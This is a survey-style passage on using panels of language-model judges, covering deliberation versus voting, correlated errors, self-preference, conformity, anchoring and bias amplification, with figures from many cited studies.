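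The balance measure also penalises some useful discussions. If one judge points out a decisive fact and everyone agrees in the next round, all the disagreement disappears at once and balance is zero. Several studies found that most of the benefit of discussion comes from this first exchange. A low score therefore justifies reading the transcript, but not rejecting the verdict.

The models in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* rarely changed their positions, but the tone of their instructions strongly affected how much agreement they expressed. They strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies when the instructions were friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when the instructions were hostile.

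In discussions between two models, the few changes of position mostly came after a concession, where a model strongly agreed with a message that had challenged its view. Models switched their choice in 55% of these turns in mixed pairs and in all of them in the other pairs, but each type of pair had at most 20 such turns.

Discussion had a larger effect on how firmly one model stood by its earlier reasons. After reading a challenge that it still disputed, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.7 after neutral filler text. Another model, Inkling, hardly changed its rating. The paper suggests giving participants different information or tools, because models that have all read the same prompt seldom have anything new to tell one another.

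### Which tasks favour deliberation

The case for deliberation is strongest when judges choose between two answers and one has a specific fault that a judge can miss but can verify once another judge points it out. LLMBar comes close to this situation, and deliberation beat voting on it with all four models. The safety evaluations with divided roles show a similar advantage. But the LLMBar result comes from a single study that tested older models and gave voting much less compute than deliberation.

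There is little reason to use deliberation when judges have a reference answer or are already right about nine times in ten. The evidence is also against using it to give marks on a scale, since the single judge in the study by Song and colleagues did better on average than every pair of judges that discussed their marks. For general preferences between chatbot replies, the results are too close to guessing to support either method.

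None of the judging studies here makes all the comparisons a fair test needs, and most use small or outdated models. The evidence that deliberation often beats one average judge is fairly secure. For evaluation, it remains unproven that deliberation beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute, or judges reconsidering their evaluations alone. An evaluator with a few hundred labelled items can test this by running the same judges with and without access to one another's views, then counting the errors corrected and the correct judgements changed to wrong ones in each case.

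## Correlated errors: when the judges are wrong together

Voting and deliberation both rely on judges making different mistakes. If every judge overlooks the same error in an essay, the vote will miss it too, and no judge will raise it in discussion. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel usually provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member independently has the same probability of picking the right one. If that probability is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If it is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

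If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If all nine always give the same answer, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and the evaluator could use one judge instead.

Real panels fall in between, even when no judge copies another. Suppose that 80% of items are straightforward and 20% are misleading. Each judge is right on 80% of the straightforward items and 30% of the misleading ones, still 70% overall. A majority of nine is now right about 80% of the time instead of 90%. Adding judges barely changes this, because a large panel gets nearly every straightforward item right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

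### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure the problem, an evaluator writes a list for each judge, with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two judges' lists is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. If r is the average correlation over all pairs in a panel of k judges, then

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

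The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. An average of k independent measurements has 1/k of the variance of a single measurement. If the measurements have correlation r, the fraction rises to (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

| Average correlation of errors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.8 | 1 |
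|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges are worth | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Nine judges are worth | 9 | 3.5 | 2.18 | 1.2 | 1 |
| No panel can exceed | – | 5 | 2.6 | 1.25 | 1 |

The last row is 1/r, the limit of the effective number as the panel grows. The effective number does not measure accuracy, since two excellent judges that fail on the same few items can still be more accurate than nine independent poor ones. It also depends on the items, because the same judges' errors will usually be more correlated on a test with more misleading items.

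### Nine judges, two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Its nine judges came from seven model families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two tests, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three tests had 1,000 items, and the human reference for each item was the majority label from 100 people. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

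| Test | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Expected from independent votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. Most of the judges added little. On MNLI, five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

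Kohli calculated the expected figures by simulating judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation allowed for three levels of item difficulty, based on how much the human raters disagreed. An item can be easy for people and misleading for models, so the expected figures may be too high.

Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they might seem. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, an accuracy of 90.9%. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since accuracy fell to 63.1% on items where at least one judge disagreed.

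Some of these errors may occur because the models share a broader definition of "contradiction" than the human raters used. On the MNLI items that every judge got wrong, about half of the mistakes were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain the correlation. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

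On the three tests with 100 raters, groups of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. This comparison is rough because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item instead of following ten particular people, and because the reference came from the same raters.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the MNLI panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

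Kohli's judges voted once and never read one another's answers, so these figures describe a panel before any discussion. A deliberating panel of the same models would start with about two votes' worth of evidence. Whether exchanging reasons would have corrected the shared mistakes is untested. A program such as CollabEval, which opens a discussion only when judges disagree, would not have opened one for the 29 unanimous errors.

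### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

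Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the second leaderboard. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the second leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

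Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. The similarity measure is calculated like Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement defined as how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two judges that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

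Neither study establishes why. Companies train on overlapping data, and some train their models on the output of other models. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models that agree on an answer marked wrong may be right.

Judges of very different kinds can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three recent language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models judged essays, conversations and chatbot answers that people had already rated. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0%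 of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind as Jev, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, the judges share errors because nobody told them the standard, and an evaluator could correct some of those errors with a better rubric or marked examples. The researchers have not tested this explanation, which fits Jev and the three language models better than the Decider.

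### Favouring a relative's work

A judge that makes the same error as the model it evaluates will probably accept that model's mistake. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, most of all those from its own company, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

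Goel and colleagues studied AI judges that marked written answers without a key. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the same questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

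Measuring a judge's preference for its own model family is difficult when one family writes better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare one another's answers 9,312 times. No judge read its own output. The obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge almost none. Most of this difference arose because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

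The researchers then kept the candidate fixed and varied the judge. Gemma's answers, for example, won 54.3% of comparisons before the Gemma judge and 45.9% before the other three. By this method every family favoured its own:

| Family | Gemma 2 | Yi 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra support from its own judge, in points | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Familiar wording may explain some of the preference. Judges found the text of their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. This suggests that hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, though it doesn't prove that familiarity causes it. In the medical tests by Ansari and colleagues, revealing the names weakened self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges in the four-family study were older models that changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped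 places, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

Clear criteria do not remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges checked requirements that a computer can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or a program passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models, though both rates were low, since its verdicts on code were 97% accurate. The two Llama models were instead stricter with their own medical answers than with other models' answers. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but did not eliminate it.

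Judges can make correlated errors without coordinating, whereas deliberate score inflation would require coordination. If an evaluator puts two models related to the tested model on a panel, their votes may be biased in the same direction.

### What a discussion can add

Discussion passes information between judges, but it cannot supply a fact that none of them has. If an essay misdates a treaty and no judge knows the correct year, ten rounds of discussion will not reveal it. The judges may only become more confident, as in Estornell and Liu's echo-chamber theorem, where repeated responses eventually outweigh the item itself.

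However, a group can sometimes correct an error of reasoning, such as a miscalculation, even when every member got the answer wrong at first, because the members already have everything they need to find the mistake. This happened with some of the maths problems that Du and colleagues tested.

The case for discussion is stronger when one judge knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone shares point to a wrong choice and the facts only one person holds point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models.

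In one of them, four models have to choose where to evacuate people. One option lies across a bridge that looks safe. One model knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do.

On three tasks of this kind, copies of GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards. When each copy had all the facts from the start, it chose correctly 73.3% of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Across the full set of tasks, groups of 15 different models averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

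The models could use a missing fact once somebody mentioned it, but they rarely asked what information the others had and soon settled on what they shared. People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on facts only one member held. Li, Naito and Shirado found that a simple communication structure substantially improved the models' results.

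Judges on an ordinary panel all read the same item, so they differ only in what they know and notice. If a designer gives each judge a separate source to consult, every judge should report what it found before any of them proposes a verdict.

### More accurate, but worth fewer votes

Discussion can make a verdict more accurate while making the judges less independent. Suppose three independent judges are each right on 65% of items, so that their majority is right on about 72%. If they instead discuss each item until they all agree, and the agreed answer is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by about three percentage points. But the effective number of votes falls from three to one, because the judges always give the same answer.

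*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The copies revised their answers just as often in a control condition where they couldn't see one another's answers as when they could.

| Result | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
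| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with revising alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. In longer discussions of questions on which the three copies had first disagreed, they were together worth between 1.02 and 1.07 votes after twelve rounds, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for copies that revised alone. When a group that had split two to one at first later became unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

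A low effective number after discussion is not harmful in itself. Three judges that had pooled all their knowledge would also give identical answers, and the formula would count them as one vote, though a better-informed one. But an evaluator may mistake a 3–0 verdict for three separate confirmations. An evaluator who wants to know how varied a panel is should therefore calculate the effective number from first-round judgements.

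### Choosing more varied judges

Asking one model several times is the least promising remedy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same judge on LLMBar had error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. At those levels, five verdicts are worth only 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes. Making the output more random adds variety at first, but discussion can remove that variety. When *The Cost of Consensus* raised the randomness of its Qwen models, agreement after three rounds was only 1 to 3 points lower than at the lower setting.

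Drawing judges from different model families helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's study, the errors of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, partly because the panel had two fewer judges and partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Yang, Hou and Yang's mixed panels also did worse than independent judges of the same accuracy would have.

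Mixing model families is still a sensible protection against self-preference, but to reduce shared errors, an evaluator should choose judges whose errors have a low measured correlation. Measuring this takes a modest number of labelled items, since Kohli's estimates settled after about 200. Halving the average correlation to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

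### Weighting the votes

Suppose two judges nearly always agree and a third is independent. Under a simple majority, the pair decides nearly every verdict, even though together they provide little more evidence than one judge. Weighting the votes to account for this correlation reduces the pair's influence.

Kohli tried several ways of weighting the judges and measured how much each closed the gap between the panel's real accuracy and that of independent judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, lowered it to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

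More flexible methods may do better. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that older methods assume judges fall into separate groups, such as workers from one organisation, while language models overlap in many ways at once through shared data, designs and prompts. But no weighting can recover a correct answer that no judge gave, and on MNLI all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. The robust averages described earlier have the same limit.

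The program running a deliberating panel can also filter what the judges read, as in Estornell and Liu's pruning. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) uses the effective number of votes to argue for passing on messages that disagree and dropping repeated majority answers. This can help only if at least one judge disagrees.

### Checking agreement against evidence

The remaining option is to bring in information from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) had three small models accept or reject short factual claims from memory. The false claims were true ones with a number or a name changed. Of the false numbers that GPT-4o could detect, all three models accepted 15.9%, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. The rate for false names was lower, at 3.1%, but it was 18 times the rate expected from independent errors.

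Their method first tests the panel on claims with known answers. It treats the panel as risky if three conditions hold:

- The average correlation between the judges' false acceptances is above 0.15.
- Unanimous false acceptances occur more than 1.5 times as often as independence predicts.
- In a statistical test, chance alone would produce at least as many unanimous false acceptances less than 5% of the time.

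If the panel is risky, the same three judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. The table shows the results for claims that contain numbers, with calls counted per 300 claims.

| What the judges recheck with a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims on which they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
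| Claims that the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements, as many systems do, left 20.1% of false claims accepted because all three judges had agreed they were true. Rechecking accepted claims caught these errors with about half the calls needed to check everything. However, the judges had rejected 42% of the true claims, and the method did not recheck those. It therefore suits cases where accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one.

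The perfect scores depend on good references. With a weak search tool on scientific claims, false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. References also did not help with every kind of error. Judges that rechecked everything accepted 13.8% of self-contradictory false claims with references, but only 1.3% without them.

The risk test determines only whether to begin rechecking, and its result can go out of date. It correctly showed little shared risk on the self-contradictory claims. But after Zhou and Lin replaced those with false numbers, an evaluator relying on the old result would have accepted 42.9% of the false claims. Zhou and Lin recommend repeating the test regularly on newly labelled items.

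An evaluator can check factual claims against a reference, but no reference states whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4. The evaluator can instead ask human raters to mark a random sample of the essays on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ.

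## Anchoring and conformity: when judges yield to one another

Suppose a judge gives an essay a 4, reads two other evaluations, and lowers the score to 3. The final score alone doesn't show why. Another judge may have pointed out a real flaw, or the judge may have given in because it was outnumbered, which is conformity. It might also have lowered the score on a second reading without seeing the other evaluations.

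### Separating the three causes

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a way to separate these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer. In the first condition, it only reconsidered the question. In the second, it also saw which options the other copies had chosen, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well.

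The researchers sorted the 5,200 first answers by how little it took to change them:

| What it took to change the answer | Share of answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' choices | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |

About a third of the answers never changed, and a few changed in ways that fit none of these rows. Of the answers that stayed the same on a second look, 29.3% changed once the copy saw the others' choices without their reasons. Reasoning comes last in this sorting, so a change counts as an effect of reasoning only if nothing else had already changed the answer.

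The 29.3% is probably too high as a measure of conformity. In 1,094 cases, an answer stayed the same on a second look alone but changed when the copy saw the others' choices, and in 581 cases the reverse happened. If seeing the choices had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal, so up to half of the larger one could be random variation. The rates also differ widely between models. On the same questions, a second look alone changed 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% from Qwen3-Plus.

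Reading one another's reasoning did not make the copies more accurate as a group than reconsidering alone. The majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases.

### Outnumbered judges and bad reasons

To test how peers' answers influence a model, Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single right answer among three wrong ones had little effect. On an essay panel, that answer could come from the only judge that noticed the misdated treaty.

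Requiring a judge to give a reason for every change may not prevent conformity, because the judge can adopt a bad reason. In another experiment, the researchers picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. They told each model that it had previously chosen the right answer, then showed it one peer that favoured a wrong one. The table gives the share of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

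| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that does not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose cases where GPT-4o was vulnerable. Still, a plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive message for all three models, and GPT-4o yielded more often even to text irrelevant to the question. The longer messages may have been persuasive partly because of their length.

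A better rule requires judges to cite evidence that a reader can check. The council that graded oral exams at New York University had to cite the transcript whether it changed a score or kept it. A judge could still quote a passage that doesn't support its point, but a reader can catch this by checking the quote.

Telling judges to resist their peers is not enough either. Hao and colleagues predicted which copies were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and instructed the top fifth to think independently. In that group, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no measurable effect on accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to find right answers at risk of being changed. In practice an evaluator has no answer key, so the instruction blocks corrections along with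 errors.

### A score from an earlier evaluation

A number can influence a judge even when no other judge is present, which is called the anchoring effect. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

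Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score has a similar effect on AI judges. Eight models marked the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt either gave no history, described the text as a revision, or added an attempt number and a random score below 4, presented as the result of a previous evaluation. The researchers ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four levels of randomness. They attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained about 185,000 usable scores.

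The table compares marks given with an earlier score in the prompt to marks given with no history.

| Judge | Change in average mark | Change in pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
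| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average mark fell by a statistically significant amount for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The two increases in pass rate could be due to chance. Marks for code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries.

The size of the earlier score did not always matter. When GPT-4.1 marked one piece of creative writing, its average fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, lower earlier scores led to lower marks. The judges may have reacted partly to learning that the text had failed before, which would be reasonable if the earlier score were real. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high earlier scores, so their experiment does not show whether these would raise a judge's marks.

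They tried two remedies on a single summary marked by GPT-4.1. Without either, the earlier score lowered the mark by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 when the model had to analyse each criterion before scoring and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to ignore the history.

The warning worked better on a different task, classifying commercial messages as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. Human labels served as the correct answers. On 219 messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier evaluation. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. On 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Evaluators can avoid this problem by leaving out old verdicts that the judge does not need.

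### When to show the scores

Judges on a panel may still benefit from seeing one another's scores. In the strict-and-lenient experiment by Song and colleagues, hiding the scores made the pair agree less with human raters. This is compatible with the finding on random scores, because a random score can only mislead, while a score from a judge that has read the essay may be informative.

If the judges record their first-round scores privately, they cannot anchor on one another's scores in that round, and they can still use those scores afterwards.

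It also makes sense for a final judge that took no part in the panel's discussion to score the item once before reading that discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, read six responses attributed to named people, and answer again. Six judges then rated this final answer twice, once with those responses in view and once without. The ratings changed when the judges could see the responses, making the peers' influence on the answer look larger for some judges and smaller for others. Guerra and colleagues compare the blind rating to a clinical trial in which the doctors assessing patients don't know who received the treatment.

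### Right answers abandoned

Conformity does the most harm when a judge that was right gives in to the others. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked for this in ten groups of three models, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models in each group answered questions, read one another's reasoning for two rounds and voted.

On commonsense questions, all ten groups' votes were less accurate after discussion than before, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Accuracy also fell in seven groups on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and in four on school maths. The worst case was a group of one Llama and two Mistral models, which fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Many of these differences are small compared with the margin of error, but answers changed from right to wrong more often than the reverse.

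Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found that when a copy changed its answer after seeing its peers' choices, it went from wrong to right slightly more often than from right to wrong. The two studies may differ because of the models they used, since a group with weak members has more wrong answers to pass on. Wynn and colleagues also did not test models reconsidering alone, so the models might have abandoned some of their right answers even without seeing their peers' answers.

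A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model shared it. This may be partly because such questions are hard and the model was unsure to begin with. But Hao and colleagues varied how many peers were correct and showed that this number also has an effect of its own.

Wynn and colleagues then tried an incentive, telling each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. Political scientists have found that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they are paid for accuracy. The models, however, did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment shows little about how models trained with such a reward would behave.

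### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Another approach is to control how agreeable each participant is. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight versions of a prompt, ranging from a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers to a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree. They tested the possible pairings of these prompts on commonsense questions, using two copies of Qwen3-32B, two of Llama 3.3 70B, or one of each.

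| Pair | No persona | Worst pairing | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models | 83.6% | 82.0% (two peacemakers) | 83.9% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% (two troublemakers) |

Yao and colleagues recommend pairing an agreeable model with a less agreeable one, because the best pairings across their tests were usually of this kind. The gains are small, though, and picking the best of dozens of pairings on the same questions exaggerates them. A single Qwen model scored 85.5%, more than any pairing in their table. Their finding that two very agreeable models make a poor pair is more useful.

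GPT-5-mini also rated how far each model echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Models with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often (correlation 0.90). GPT-5-mini could see the models' answers change when it made these ratings, so the two measures are not fully independent.

Adding a separate judge to choose between the two final answers raised the Qwen pair's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7%. With a judge, the pair could reach a verdict without one model giving in to the other. The comparison somewhat overstates the judge's benefit, because two models that still disagree cannot settle the matter by voting. The judge's own agreeableness made little difference.

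These results suggest that it is better to protect dissent when it arises than to assign a judge to dissent. A judge told always to object can destabilise a verdict, as happened in the experiments with critics. A program can instead let a judge in the minority keep its verdict, leave out any instruction to reach consensus, and pass the minority's reasons to a final judge or a human. In the essay example, the observation about the last paragraph would then count even if the judge that made it had not persuaded the other two.

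### How a shared bias grows

In a panel of identical judges, all the judges may start with the same slight bias. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had six copies of GPT-3.5 compare 148 pairs of answers, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Over seven rounds, each judge read the others' opinions and revised its own. A second panel had six copies of GPT-4.

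The outcome depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, the GPT-3.5 judges settled within one or two rounds on a strong preference for their own model's answers, and their agreement with human raters fell. The bias was weaker at higher temperatures. The GPT-4 panel also came to favour its own model's answers.

Okawa explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Let m be the panel's average position, from −1 if every judge picks one answer to +1 if every judge picks the other. Then, leaving out random fluctuations,

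next m = tanh((λ × z × m + h) / T)

where λ is the strength of conformity, z the number of other judges each one reads, h the judges' own leaning and T the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose 60% of judges initially favour the answer from their own model, so m is 0.2. Let λ × z be 1 and h be 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share grows to 77% after one round, 93% after two and 98% after three. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 57% after one round and 56% after two. In large groups, the tipping point is where λ × z / T equals 1, but in a panel of six the change is more gradual.

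In the counting model described earlier, judges followed one another in proportion to the votes, so their average belief did not tend to drift. Here, a small majority has a disproportionate influence and grows with each round.

The formula suggests letting each judge read fewer of the others, or making the judges less alike. Okawa tested the second idea with ten judges whose temperatures ranged from 1.3 to 1.7. These judges showed less self-preference and agreed with humans more often than judges that all used the same temperature. However, these temperatures are unusually high, and *The Cost of Consensus* found that raising the temperature barely reduced agreement. Okawa also varied only the temperature, not whether the judges could read one another, so some of the drift might have occurred even if they had revised alone.

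### Hidden anchors

Other models of deliberation give each participant something that resists the group. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) propose that every participant has an internal belief, its hidden anchor, that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. Unlike the earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues put in the prompt, this anchor comes from the model itself. After each round,

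new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

where α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the anchor.

Suppose every participant gives a diagnosis a 60% chance, but all their anchors are at 95%. Because the participants agree, they don't influence one another. With β at 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, their belief in the diagnosis still rises to 72%, 80% and then 85% over three rounds.

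An older theory, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, instead ties each participant to the belief it stated first. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) applies it to language models and concludes that the group's final beliefs are weighted averages of its members' initial beliefs. If so, no participant could end up more confident than the most confident one was at the start.

Pokharel and Dantu found that models can exceed that limit. In their tests, three copies of a model diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms over five rounds, each reading one neighbour's answer. In one case, copies of Llama 3.1 70B began with about 60% confidence in the right diagnosis, COVID, and reached 93%. Llama's confidence in the right diagnosis rose more than 10 points above its highest starting level in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

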